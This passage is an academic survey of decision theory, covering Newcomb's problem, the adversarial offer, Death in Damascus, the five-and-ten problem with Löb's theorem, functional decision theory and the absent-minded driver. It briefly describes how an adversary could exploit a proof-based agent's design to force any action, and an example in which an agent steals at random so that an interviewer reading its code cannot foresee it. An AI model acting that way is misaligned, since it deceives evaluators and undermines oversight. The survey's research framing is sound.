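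Near-perfect accuracy is another matter. Neal argues that a predictor could reach a figure such as 99.99% only by simulating the participant's thoughts in detail. He assumes that a detailed simulation of a person would be conscious. A participant then can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulation, and should give each a probability of 1/2. If she is real, taking one box costs her $1,000. If she is the simulation, it causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box. The average effect is

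1/2 × (−1,000) + 1/2 × 1,000,000 = $499,500

So causal decision theory also recommends taking one box. Because two people face the choice, the total benefit is $999,000, which equals the loss in the original table. The off-diagonal cases remain possible in this calculation, and the agent takes one box because her choice may cause the prediction.

The conclusion requires a simulated person to care what the real one gets. If she doesn't, causal decision theory again recommends taking both boxes, but Neal finds such indifference bizarre. He also shows that the agent should not treat all her copies as one person. If the predictor runs three independent simulations and follows the majority, the best policy is to take both boxes about once in 6,000 times. The real participant then occasionally collects the extra $1,000, while two of the three simulations almost never both do so, and the policy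 earns eight cents more on average than always taking one box. Neal limits his conclusions to human beings. An AI system on a digital computer would be easy to copy exactly, but he thinks it unclear whether the copy and the original would be separate conscious beings, or whether the same choice would be right.

### A contested yardstick

People disagree about whether an agent that takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem loses anything by its choice, though they agree on how much money each agent takes home. Calling the $999,000 difference a loss assumes that the correlation between choice and prediction should count in evaluating the choice.

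Philosophers who object to counting non-causal correlations often cite the smoking lesion problem. Suppose that smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. Let smoking be worth 1 and cancer −100, and suppose that 20% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers get cancer. Smoking then has a conditional expected utility of 1 − 20 = −19, and not smoking has −5. By the measure used for the unfactored agent, smoking lowers expected utility by 14, although giving it up wouldn't prevent any cancers. Neal knows of nobody who thinks a person in this position should abstain.

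Evidential decision theorists usually reply that a smoker would already have noticed a craving. Once she knows about the craving, her decision is no further evidence of the lesion, so the loss disappears and smoking is better by 1. Evidential expected utility therefore depends on what the agent knows. The reply doesn't cover Neal's variant in which everyone has the same desire to smoke and the lesion influences which decision theory people follow. In that variant, no craving reveals the lesion before the decision, so smoking again seems to have the lower evidential expected utility.

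Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that philosophers rank decision theories without first defining what it means for one to perform well. He proposes to imagine a policy-maker who could make a whole population follow a theory d, perhaps through education, and to measure the average utility that would result. For Newcomb's problem this is

1,000 × P(both boxes taken under d) + 1,000,000 × P(one box predicted under d)

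Let Δ be the increase in the probability that the predictor expects both boxes when the policy-maker imposes causal instead of evidential decision theory. Evidential decision theory then does better by 1,000,000Δ − 1,000, so causal decision theory wins only if Δ is below 0.001. A predictor that relies on age and education may be right 90% of the time and still have a Δ of zero, because teaching people a new theory doesn't change their age or schooling. A predictor that reads eye movements or brain activity may detect the new theory, in which case Δ will be larger.

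| Measure | Better choice | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility given the action | One box | $799,000 |
| Expected utility with the prediction held fixed | Both boxes | $1,000 |
| Sjölander's measure, Δ = 0 | Both boxes | $1,000 |
| Sjölander's measure, Δ = 0.8 | One box | $799,000 |

Sjölander also proposes his own theory, in which agents should maximise their own utility under each possible act rather than a population average. He proves that it is optimal by his measure if agents' beliefs are correct and a theory affects utility only through the acts it recommends. The second condition fails when Newcomb's predictor responds to the theory itself. Sjölander's theory recommends taking both boxes, so it does no better there than causal decision theory.

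His measure ranks theories, not acts, so it doesn't end the disagreement. A causal decision theorist can agree that, when Δ is large, people would be richer if they had been taught to take one box, and still take both once the contents are fixed. But someone who designs an agent before the predictor examines it is in the position of Sjölander's policy-maker, and has a reason to make the agent take one box whenever Δ is above 0.001.

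## The adversarial offer: paying for boxes that are probably empty

Causal decision theorists who leave Newcomb's problem with only $1,000 can say that nobody offered them more. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a case, the adversarial offer, where they can't say this, because they could walk away and lose nothing. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. Her predictions are right 75% of the time, and both of them know this. The buyer has no way to randomize his choice that the seller can't predict.

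With the prediction as B, the buyer's net gains are:

| | Box 1 predicted | Box 2 predicted | No purchase predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys box 1 | −$1 | $2 | $2 |
| Buys box 2 | $2 | −$1 | $2 |
| Declines | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A causal decision theorist can't affect yesterday's prediction, so he evaluates every option with the same probabilities. Let p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that the seller predicted box 1 and box 2. Box 1 is full unless she predicted it, so buying it seems to be worth

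3(1 − p₁) − 1 = 2 − 3p₁

and likewise for box 2. The two probabilities add up to at most 1, so they cannot both exceed 1/2. At least one box therefore seems to be worth $0.50 or more, and he buys it.

But the box he buys is full only if the seller was wrong about him, so his real expected value is 0.25 × 3 − 1 = −$0.25. An unfactored agent declines and gets $0, so the loss from factoring is $0.25. The buyer accepts this figure as soon as he has paid, because his purchase is evidence that his box is probably empty. If he knows how he makes decisions, he can predict that he will regret buying.

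### The likeness to the three-action game

Oesterheld and Conitzer do not make the comparison, but their offer has almost the same structure as Armstrong's game with the actions l, r and c. Two tempting actions pay only off the diagonal, and a plain third action is really the best. When W is 1, Armstrong's entries for l and r against each other are the same as those for the two boxes: −1 on the diagonal and 2 off it. For a larger W, the seller can charge $W and put $(2W + 1) in each box she fills. One box then always seems to be worth at least (2W + 1)/2 − W = $0.50, but the real value of buying is

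(2W + 1)/4 − W = 1/4 − W/2

When W is 1,000, the buyer loses $499.75 on average, and there is again no limit.

The remaining payoffs differ. Doing c yields −1 on the diagonal, whereas declining always yields 0. Both boxes are also full if no purchase is predicted, so both are worth buying in the third column, where l and r yield 0. Despite these differences, the factored agent never declines under either the equilibrium rule or the fixed-distribution rule, because a coin toss between the boxes beats declining in every column, by $0.50, $0.50 and $2.

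A causal decision theorist would choose c in Armstrong's game, where the action causes the copying, but would buy a box here, where the purchase does not cause the prediction.

### Choices that undermine themselves

The offer is what philosophers call an unstable decision. Gallow, in *Escaping the Cycle*, calls a choice between two options self-undermining if whichever option the agent chose would then look worse than the other. The classic example is Death in Damascus, which Gibbard and Harper brought into decision theory. Death tells a traveller in Damascus that they will meet tomorrow. The traveller can stay or flee to Aleppo, but Death has already predicted the choice, never errs, and will be waiting in the predicted city. If survival is worth 1,000 and death 0, the traveller gets 0 either way. The traveller regrets either choice but loses nothing by it, because there is no third action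 they could have taken instead.

*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) uses a version in which fleeing costs $1 to show how a causal agent might deliberate. Suppose the traveller is 90% confident of staying. Death is then probably in Damascus, so staying seems to be worth $100 and fleeing $899. As the traveller becomes more confident of fleeing, Death is more likely to be in Aleppo, so fleeing looks less attractive. On the philosopher James Joyce's account, deliberation ends when both options look equally good, which happens when the probability of staying is 50.05% and each option seems to be worth $499.50. Joyce permits either choice at that point. Frank Arntzenius, who has a similar account, thinks the theory only settles what the traveller should believe. In reality the traveller dies in either city, and an agent who chooses with those odds wastes the dollar almost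 half the time.

The same kind of deliberation doesn't stop the buyer from losing money. Leaning towards either box makes the other look better, so his beliefs settle where he is equally confident of taking either. But declining is no more attractive than before, because buying either box still seems to gain him at least $0.50. He therefore buys one, and loses $0.25 on average if the seller can predict which.

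Levinstein and Soares sharpen the point by adding a third destination. The traveller can climb Mount Olympus, which is worth −$1 if Death is elsewhere and $500 if Death is there, because a traveller who dies on Olympus gets to talk with the gods. Going to either city seems better than climbing, no matter where Death is, so any standard causal theory rules out the climb. The traveller goes to a city and gets $0, which is $500 less than the climb would have yielded.

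Some causal decision theorists also require a choice to be ratifiable, meaning that it still looks best once the agent knows he will make it. In the adversarial offer, this requirement rules out every option, including declining. A buyer who knew he would take box 1 would prefer box 2, and vice versa, while an agent who knew he would decline would think both boxes were probably full and would prefer to buy one.

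### A coin the seller cannot predict

Suppose the seller has filled one box and the buyer tosses a private, fair coin to choose between them. The box he chooses is full half the time, so his real value is now positive, at 3 × 1/2 − 1 = $0.50. An unfactored agent would also toss the coin. This is the dispute over independent randomness again, and the defenders of randomising are right when the buyer has such a coin.

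Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, thinks a good causal theory leads to something similar without a coin. On this view, a choice must maximise expected utility when the agent makes it, so the buyer should stay undecided. If the seller can't foresee how this indecision will end, the buyer profits on average. If the seller can foresee it, Schwarz finds no stable choice and no stable state of indecision, though declining still seems intuitively better than buying. Schwarz can understand the view that rationality neither permits nor forbids any option in that case, but sees no appeal in the claim that buying is right.

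Ordinary causal reasoning, however, gives the buyer little reason to use a coin. By his calculation, a toss is worth the average of the two boxes, which is never more than the better one. He is willing to toss only if the boxes seem equally good, and even then any other way of choosing between them would seem just as good. He therefore wouldn't pay a cent for a coin that would raise his real value from −$0.25 to $0.50. The philosopher Arif Ahmed constructed a version of Death in Damascus with the same problem. Fleeing is free, and for $1 the traveller can buy a truly random coin, whose result is the only thing Death cannot predict. Tossing it gives an even chance of survival, for a real value of $499. But one of the two cities always seems to be worth at least $500, so a causal agent chooses a city without buying the coin, and dies.

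The seller can also punish randomising. If she fills neither box whenever she predicts a coin toss, a buyer who tosses and buys will lose his dollar. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that this might backfire, because a buyer who thinks she expects a toss will assume that both boxes are empty and decline. They therefore suggest that she watch him and empty the boxes if she sees him toss a coin. Tossing then causes the loss, so a buyer who reasons causally goes back to buying a box without tossing a coin.

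Another possibility is that the seller predicts by simulating the buyer. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, develop the idea, which Neal applied to Newcomb's problem, that an agent should then take seriously the possibility of being the simulation. Suppose she runs one simulation with its own random numbers, and that the buyer and the simulation both care only about the real buyer's money. If the buyer takes each box with probability x, his real value is

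2x × (3(1 − x) − 1) = 4x − 6x²

The best policy is to take each box with probability 1/3 and decline with probability 1/3, which earns about $0.67 on average. This beats an even toss between the boxes because the seller sometimes predicts no purchase and fills both. A causal buyer who thinks he is equally likely to be real or simulated can also endorse this policy. Under it, buying a box is worth $1 if he is real and about $0.33 if he is simulated, while declining is worth nothing if he is real and about $1.33 if he is simulated. Both options average about $0.67, so he has no reason to change the probabilities.

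This agrees with a general result that Cooper and colleagues discuss for agents that depend on one another only through exact copies. But the approach needs randomness. If the buyer and the simulation were both certain to decline, buying would seem to be worth 2 to the real buyer and 0 to the simulated one, or 1 on average, so declining would no longer look best. All the methods in the paper also require predictions to vary continuously with the agent's choice probabilities. A seller who empties both boxes if there is any chance the buyer will toss a coin violates that condition.

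### Whether such a seller could exist

Neal doubts that forbidding randomness is coherent. He argues from a different unstable problem, in which a participant has a button that switches her provisional choice between one box and two, and the choice becomes final at a moment she can't foresee. Whenever causal reasoning favours one option, she switches to it, which makes the other look better, so she switches again. Her final choice depends on exactly when she presses the button, which a passing thought about dinner or an uncomfortable chair could alter. She has in effect randomised without deciding to, so forbidding randomising would mean forbidding causal reasoning. Neal thinks that predicting her choice with even 80% accuracy would require a detailed simulation of her thoughts. He suggests that the adversarial offer might be impossible for the same reason, but leaves the question open.

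The seller can profit with less than 80% accuracy. If she is right about which box the buyer takes with probability 1/2 + ε, she can put any amount between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε) in each box she fills. At 51% accuracy, she could use $2.02. Buying one of the boxes then seems to gain the buyer at least one cent on average, but he really loses about one cent. People are often this predictable even when it hurts them. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds against humans by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost.

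The case is even clearer for a deterministic computer program, because a seller with its source code can run it and see which box it buys, however often it changes its choice along the way. Neal's argument may apply to some human buyers facing some sellers, but it doesn't apply to such a program.

### Paying to avoid one's own decision

The buyer loses money on average but still has a chance of winning. Oesterheld and Conitzer remove that chance by adding an earlier decision. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. The buyer cannot bind himself to decline on Tuesday, and he knows that he will buy a box. On Monday he treats that purchase like any other future event, so he expects to lose $0.25 and pays the $0.20 to avoid it. He is now certain to lose money, although he could have refused both offers and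 lost nothing. An evidential decision theorist who knew that he would reason causally on Tuesday would also pay, so the fault lies in Tuesday's decision.

Such a sequence of choices, which guarantees a loss, is called a Dutch book. Not everyone agrees that making these choices is irrational. Gallow considers a different case, with three boxes arranged in a cycle. If a predictor with 80% accuracy expects the agent to end up with box A, she leaves it empty, puts $100 in B and puts a $100 debt in C. She follows the same pattern if she predicts B or C. The agent picks a box and can then swap it for the next one for $60. Whatever the agent's odds of swapping, the next box seems to a causal agent to be worth $70 more than the one already picked, so the agent pays. But each box is worth nothing on average to whoever ends up with it, so the agent loses $60 on average, and could have picked the second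 box for free at the start.

Gallow accepts that causal agents will lose this money but denies that any single choice is irrational. An agent who can't bind their later self is like people who ruin a shared pasture by each acting sensibly. Gallow adds that evidential agents also pay to avoid their own later choices. In one example, box M always contains $10 more than box L, but a predictor with 90% accuracy has added $100 to both if she expected the agent to take L. An evidential agent takes L, expecting $90. If told what was in the boxes, the agent would take M, which has an expected value of only $20. The agent would therefore pay $60 not to be told.

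Schwarz rejects the comparison with a shared pasture. People ruin a pasture because each wants more for themselves, whereas the agent's earlier and later selves want the same total. Schwarz thinks the three-box case is closer to Newcomb's problem, because the predictor puts the bill in the first box if she expects the agent to swap and leaves that box empty if she expects the agent to keep it.

Neither defence covers the original offer. It involves only one decision, so the buyer can't blame a conflict with a later self. An agent who declines gets 0 whatever the seller put in the boxes, so the buyer can't complain that the seller gave others better opportunities. Gallow is committed to a weaker causal principle, which applies only when one of two options would look better whichever the agent chose, so it doesn't recommend buying a box here.

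Oesterheld and Conitzer also look for a theory that recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem on causal grounds but doesn't recommend buying from the seller. A buyer who chose a whole plan on Monday would never pay the $0.20, but he would still buy a box when there was only one decision. A more promising theory has the buyer consider several probability distributions and judge each option by the one under which it does worst. Under one distribution box 1 is probably empty, and under another box 2 is, so both purchases look bad and he declines. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is better by $1,000 under every distribution, so he still takes both. However, he turns down both of the seller's boxes while certain that at least one is full, and some philosophers think a rational agent should always accept one of two such bets.

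## The five-and-ten problem: supposing a different output

If the buyer is a program, a seller with its source code can run it and see which box it buys. The program may also know its own source code, which creates a difficulty the human buyer didn't face. A deterministic program has only one possible output for a given input. If it declines, then "this program buys box 1" is false in the same way as "2 + 2 = 5", yet the program has to evaluate buying to compare it with declining. A logical counterfactual is a supposition about what would follow if a fixed computation had a different output. Anyone who uses one has to say which other facts would change along with the output.

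The standard illustration is the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent that cares only about money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It should take the $10. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a simple program that knows exactly how it and its surroundings work, but takes the $5 if it thinks for long enough.

### Proving that $10 is worth nothing

In their example, the world is a short program U that pays whatever the agent A takes. A knows the code of both programs and searches for proofs of sentences of this form, where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10:

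if A takes $5, U pays x; and if A takes $10, U pays y

If A finds a proof of such a sentence with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

The "if" here is a material conditional. "If p, then q" is false only when p is true and q is false, so it is true whenever p is false. Logicians call such a sentence vacuously true, as with "if 2 + 2 = 5, the Moon is made of cheese".

Let P be the sentence "if A takes $5, U pays 5; and if A takes $10, U pays 0". The second half looks wrong, since U would pay 10 if A took $10. But suppose P has a proof.

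1. A finds the proof, if it searches for long enough.
2. Since 5 is greater than 0, A takes the $5.
3. U pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. A does not take the $10, so the second half of P is vacuously true.

So if P has a proof, P is true. The formal system that A uses can reproduce these four steps, because they depend only on the code of the two programs. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" can also prove P. So P has a proof, and A finds it and takes the $5.

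Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Everything A proved is true, but it gets $5 less than a program that takes the $10. Searching longer doesn't help, because A takes the $10 only if it stops before it finds this proof.

### Löb's theorem

A formal system is a list of axioms with rules for deriving further sentences from them. Peano arithmetic, which describes the whole numbers, is the usual example. A proof is a finite text that a computer can check, so a system like Peano arithmetic can derive facts about its own proofs. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that such a system can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" only for sentences S that it can already prove.

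The argument uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "if L has a proof, then P is true." Suppose L has a proof. The system can verify that proof, so it can prove that L has one. Combining this with L gives a proof of P. This reasoning can be carried out within the system, so the system can prove that if L has a proof, P has one. Now assume the system can also prove "if P has a proof, then P is true." It can then prove that if L has a proof, P is true. This is L, so L has a proof, and therefore P has one.

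The same argument applies to the standard logics of knowledge used to model rational agents. These logics assume that whatever an agent knows is true, and that the agent knows this. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that they become inconsistent if the agent can also form self-referential sentences about its own knowledge, and proposes two logics that avoid the problem.

Löb's theorem can also help agents. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes FairBot, a program that reads its opponent's source code and cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate. When two FairBots play each other, a proof of the sentence "both cooperate" would let each prove that the other cooperates, so both would cooperate. By Löb's theorem, it follows that the sentence does have a proof. The reasoning has the same form as in the five-and-ten problem, but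 here the self-fulfilling belief benefits both players. *Math for AI safety* (2026) contrasts FairBot with CliqueBot, which cooperates only with a byte-for-byte copy of itself and so defects against an equivalent program with different formatting. It also describes recent work that formalises such games in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs, and automatically writes proofs of cooperation for pairs of programs.

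### Designs that resist spurious proofs

A favours the $5 in one respect, since finding a proof can only lead it to take the $5. Demski and Garrabrant therefore consider an agent that searches for proofs of what the two bills pay, starting with the shortest, and takes whichever bill pays more according to the first proof it finds. This agent takes the $10, because the correct payoffs are easy to prove. But if U computes the same payoffs through a long, complicated calculation, the proof of the correct payoffs has to work through that calculation. The spurious proof bypasses it and stays short, so the agent finds the spurious proof first.

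In a more reliable design, the agent immediately takes any action that it proves it will not take. A consistent proof system then can't contain such a proof, because the agent would find it and make its conclusion false. This also blocks the argument for P, which needs the step from "A finds a proof of P" to "A takes the $5". If A could prove that it would take the $5, it could also prove that it would not take the $10, so it would take the $10.

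*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes an agent that instead goes along with any proof of what it will do. For such an agent, "if there is a proof that I will take the $5, I will take the $5" is true by design. Löb's theorem then implies that such a proof exists, and an adversary could use the same method to make the agent take any action.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes another design, in which the agent lists the possible outcomes from best to worst. Starting with the best outcome, it tries to prove, for each action, that "if I take this action, I get this outcome", and it takes the first action for which it finds a proof. In the five-and-ten problem, it starts with a payoff of 10. It can't prove that taking the $5 pays 10, because if it could, it would take the $5 and get 5, contradicting the proof.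 It can prove that taking the $10 pays 10, so it takes the $10.

This works because an agent that looks for the best outcome first acts only on proofs that an action has a high payoff. When it acts on such a proof, it takes the action and gets the real payoff, so a consistent system can't contain a false proof of this kind. A proof that an action has a low payoff can be false, because an agent that acts on it avoids the action, and nothing contradicts the proof.

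Soares and Fallenstein conclude that such an agent can never prove that it will not take a given action, but there is an exception when the agent considers the $10 before the $5. Peano arithmetic can then prove that the agent takes the $10, and therefore that it does not take the $5. This proof is harmless because the agent has already made the best choice.

Even in theory, the design needs a way to tell whether a proof exists, which no computer can do in general. It also fails when used to judge a different program. Suppose the actions High, Med and Low have payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, and a program always outputs Low. Peano arithmetic proves that the program does not output Med, so "if it outputs Med, it gets 3" is vacuously true. If the design considers Med before High, it would therefore pick Med as the program's best action. Soares and Fallenstein wonder whether it makes sense to ask what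 would happen if such a program chose High, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it would count as an agent.

### Uncertainty and experiment

An agent that uses probabilities instead of proofs has a similar problem. If it is certain that it will take the $5, the probability that it takes the $10 is zero, and calculating the expected payoff given that it takes the $10 requires dividing zero by zero. Real machines are never certain of what they will do, since a cosmic ray might damage a circuit, but this does not guarantee sensible estimates. Suppose a path on the left is worth 5 and one on the right is worth 10. A machine is sure that it will go left unless a cosmic ray damages it, and the damage would reduce its payoff by 20. Given that it goes right, it expects 10 − 20 = −10, so it goes left and gets 5, although an undamaged machine that went right would get 10.

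This case also shows a weakness in using the unfactored agent as a standard. The machine takes every correlation into account and picks the action with the higher conditional expected utility, but another program would do better in its place. Its estimate for going right is correct as a conditional expectation but is a poor guide because it describes only damaged machines.

Demski and Garrabrant suggest that an agent could learn better estimates by occasionally taking each action at random, as long as it can't predict when it will do so. An agent that sometimes takes the $10 bill will learn that it pays 10. But an unexpected action may have different results from a habitual one. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a job applicant whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code and wants a guard who would never steal. A rare random theft might benefit the applicant, because the interviewer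 can't foresee it or may overlook it as an anomaly, but an applicant with a settled policy of stealing wouldn't get the job.

### Changing too little or too much

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, a causal reasoner makes the opposite error. It supposes a different output for one program while holding the identical program's output fixed, so it considers payoffs that can't occur, in which one twin cooperates and the other defects.

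The agent that takes the $5 makes a different mistake. U is either 5 or 10, so the $0 the agent expects from the $10 bill is not the payoff in any possible case, on or off the diagonal. Once the agent supposes something false, it can prove anything about the result. The wiki entry *5-and-10* gives a version in which the agent overvalues the $5 instead of undervaluing the $10. It reasons that it will never take the $5, so "I take the $5" is false and implies any utility, however high, and it therefore takes the $5.

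An agent needs to change the outputs of its copies without changing everything else. In a causal diagram, one can set a single variable and leave the other equations alone, but arithmetic facts can't be separated as easily. The post *sketch validity criterion for logical counterfactuals* considers setting 2 + 2 to 5. Nearly every other sum would change too, because we can rewrite it to include 2 + 2, and the only way to restore consistency would be to change the axioms.

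### Functional decision theory

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function that more than one physical system may compute, as two calculators may compute the same sum. Under this theory, an agent should suppose that its decision function has a different output, change everything that depends on that output, including its copies' choices and the predictions of anyone who models it accurately, and keep everything else fixed.

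Let F be the agent's decision function and x its input. The agent chooses the action a with the highest value of

E[u | do(F(x) = a)]

Causal decision theory applies "do" to the agent's physical act instead. Because of this difference, a functional agent cooperates with its twin and takes one box in Newcomb's problem. But a functional agent ignores correlations that don't come from a shared computation. If two calculators both happen to be pink, painting one green would not change the other. In the smoking lesion problem, the lesion doesn't compute anyone's decision, so a functional agent smokes.

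Yudkowsky and Soares answer the complaint that their theory relies on impossible suppositions by pointing out that causal decision theory does too. A causal agent facing a perfect predictor imagines cases in which the predictor gets this one decision wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares also consider having the agent ask what would happen if it used a different function, which is at least possible. But the predictor has modelled the function the agent actually uses, so the agent would have to imagine the predictor forecasting a different output for that function, which is still impossible.

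They admit that they have no satisfactory account of such suppositions. Their formula requires a graph showing what depends on the function's output, and they assume that the agent has one. They call how to derive this graph from observation "perhaps the largest open problem" for their theory. They are somewhat encouraged that mathematicians reason without difficulty about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction.

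The missing graph can determine the decision. Soares and Fallenstein describe a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent who does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. If the agent's graph includes the connection between the players' choices, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. At 70%, the two values are reversed. If the graph leaves out the connection, defecting always looks better. This example specifies the percentage, but no general method exists for working out how much a rough model of the agent, or an equivalent program in another language, would change with the agent's output.

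### Schwarz's objections

Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, doubts that anyone can supply the missing account. When mathematicians suppose something false, they accept whatever follows from it, including contradictions, which is how they prove that there is no largest prime. If supposing that F has a different output works the same way, then taking both boxes would leave the opaque box both empty and containing a million dollars.

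Restricting what follows from the supposition creates a problem with the agent's probabilities. An agent that supposes a different output presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic. But basic arithmetic implies the actual output, so the agent would be certain of some statements without being certain of what they imply, which violates the laws of probability. Schwarz therefore rejects Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that an existing mathematical justification for maximising expected utility also covers their theory.

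Schwarz also thinks functional decision theory changes too much when it supposes a different output. In one example, a person is deciding whether to have a child, knowing that a child would make them miserable. There is a 50% chance that their father faced the same choice and followed the theory. Life without a child is worth 100, life with one is worth 60, and never having existed is worth 0. If the theory recommends having the child, the person certainly exists and gets 60. If it recommends against, they have a 50% chance of existing, for an average of 50. The theory therefore recommends having the child. But the person already exists, and would still exist if they remained childless, so following the theory leaves them 40 worse off.

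A similar dispute arises over blackmail. In an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, a blackmailer threatens to release information that would cost her and her victim $1,000,000 each unless the victim pays her $1,000. She makes the threat only if she predicts that the victim will pay. A functional agent reasons that if its function refused to pay, she would not have threatened it, so it refuses. If she wrongly predicts payment 0.09% of the time when the victim would refuse, refusing costs the victim $900 on average, while paying costs $1,000. Schwarz replies that someone who has already received the threat can no longer choose not to be blackmailed, and would be insane to refuse a small payment that prevented ruin. At that point, refusing costs $999,000 more than paying.

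Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its view from neutral premises, and that a designer might care how often an agent attracts threats. But such a designer could instead build an agent that follows causal decision theory and has different preferences. An agent proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in will refuse to pay, one that cares about its twin's prison sentence will cooperate, and neither has to suppose anything impossible.

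### Taylor's two alternatives

Schwarz also asks why the agent shouldn't simply suppose that it is the kind of agent that makes a different choice. Such agents could exist, so the agent wouldn't be supposing anything impossible. Jessica Taylor has developed a similar idea as one of two ways to avoid logical counterfactuals.

Taylor's other alternative is to deny that there is any fact about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. While it deliberates, the agent does not know what its program will output, so several actions are possible as far as it knows. It looks for material conditionals of the form "if I do this, I get at least that much", and takes the action with the best guarantee. The proof-searching agents work this way, and it brings back the danger of spurious proofs. It also makes decisions hard to judge afterwards. Someone who has run the program knows it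 could not have done anything else, so every conditional about its other actions is vacuously true, as happened with the program that always outputs Low.

Taylor came to prefer the idea that an agent's source code depends on its policy, or complete plan. Imagine a robot that reads its source code, finds that it is program A, and then does X. When it later asks what would have happened if it had done Y, the answer cannot involve program A doing Y, because A outputs X. A robot with a policy of doing Y would have had, and read, a different program, B. Its programmers would have written B instead of A, perhaps because of different events in their past. Supposing that the robot did Y therefore means supposing a different history, which doesn't contradict arithmetic. The spurious proof also becomes harmless, since a proof about program A does not restrict what happens in a world where the agent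 runs B.

However, a world that contains a different program may differ in other ways. Suppose an agent has faced the five-and-ten problem many times, and the bill on the left has always been the $10. To evaluate going right, it imagines a program that goes right despite this experience. Such a program might be most likely to exist in a world where the bill on the right is usually worth $100. The agent would then go right and get $5. Taylor replied that it would be stranger still for a program that maximises money to take the smaller bill, but acknowledged that the case resembles the smoking lesion problem and did not consider the theory fully worked out.

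Another approach replaces the agent instead of its history. The agent calculates what U would pay if a program that always takes the $10 stood in its place. This program's output is easy to verify and doesn't depend on the agent's proofs, so the agent correctly calculates $10 and takes it. But the replacement can mislead an agent whose opponent reads its code. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* also describes PrudentBot, which cooperates with FairBot but defects against a program that always cooperates. Suppose an agent that uses replacements meets PrudentBot. It calculates a payoff of 0 for replacing itself with an unconditional cooperator, because PrudentBot would defect, and 1 for replacing itself with an unconditional defector. It therefore defects and gets 1, while FairBot would have got 2.

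More recent work on learning agents relies on prediction instead. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives a mathematical framework for agents that predict both their own actions and their observations. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do, so it reasons like an evidential decision theorist. As long as it remains uncertain about its own output, it does not have to suppose that a known computation has a different output.

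## The absent-minded driver: sub-agents that share one goal

A program that might be running in a simulation has to act without knowing which of its own runs it is in. A forgetful person can be in a similar position. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a driver who must take the second exit from a highway to get home, which is worth 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and driving past both exits leads to a motel, worth 1. The two exits look alike, and when the driver reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other.

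The driver may have to decide twice, so we can treat him as two sub-agents, one at each junction. The seller of the boxes profited from the buyer's mistakes, but these sub-agents share every payoff, so if they do badly, it is because they fail to coordinate.

### The best plan

Since the junctions look the same, the driver's plan can only specify one probability, p, of continuing at any junction. He leaves at the first junction with probability 1 − p, leaves at the second with probability p(1 − p), and reaches the motel with probability p². The plan is therefore worth

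4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3, so an unfactored driver continues with probability 2/3. Always continuing is worth 1 and always leaving is worth 0. Randomizing helps because getting home requires different actions at the two junctions, and only chance can make this driver's actions differ. With a working memory he would get 4, but no plan available to him achieves that, so the 8/3 shortfall comes from forgetting, not from factoring.

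Itzhak Gilboa responded to the puzzle by replacing the driver with two agents who are equally likely to act first. In the two-slot notation, a is one agent's action at its junction and a' is the other's.

| | Other agent continues | Other agent leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Agent continues | 1 | 2 |
| Agent leaves | 2 | 0 |

The off-diagonal cases, which were impossible in the game against the copying opponent, do occur here because the driver tosses a separate coin at each junction. The shared-odds rule is therefore correct, and it gives p² + 4p(1 − p) again. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, point out that Gilboa's game also has an equilibrium in which one agent leaves and the other continues, which yields 2. The driver can't use this equilibrium because he doesn't know which agent he is.

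### Changing the plan at a junction

Suppose first that the driver can't use a lottery and has planned to continue. When he reaches a junction, he reviews his plan. Since the plan takes him through both junctions, he assigns a probability of 1/2 to being at each. Leaving now seems to be worth 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 4 = 2, while continuing is worth 1. He now wants to change his plan, even though he has learned nothing new, since he always knew he would come to a junction. If he reasons like this at every junction, he leaves at the first and gets 0.

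The same thing happens with a lottery. If he continues with probability 2/3, then in three trips he reaches the first junction three times and the second twice on average, so he gives the first junction a probability of 3/5. Suppose he now chooses a new p for this junction and any later one. From the first junction the new plan is worth 4p − 3p², and from the second it is worth 4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p. On average it seems to be worth

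3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p) = 1.6 + 1.2p − 1.8p²

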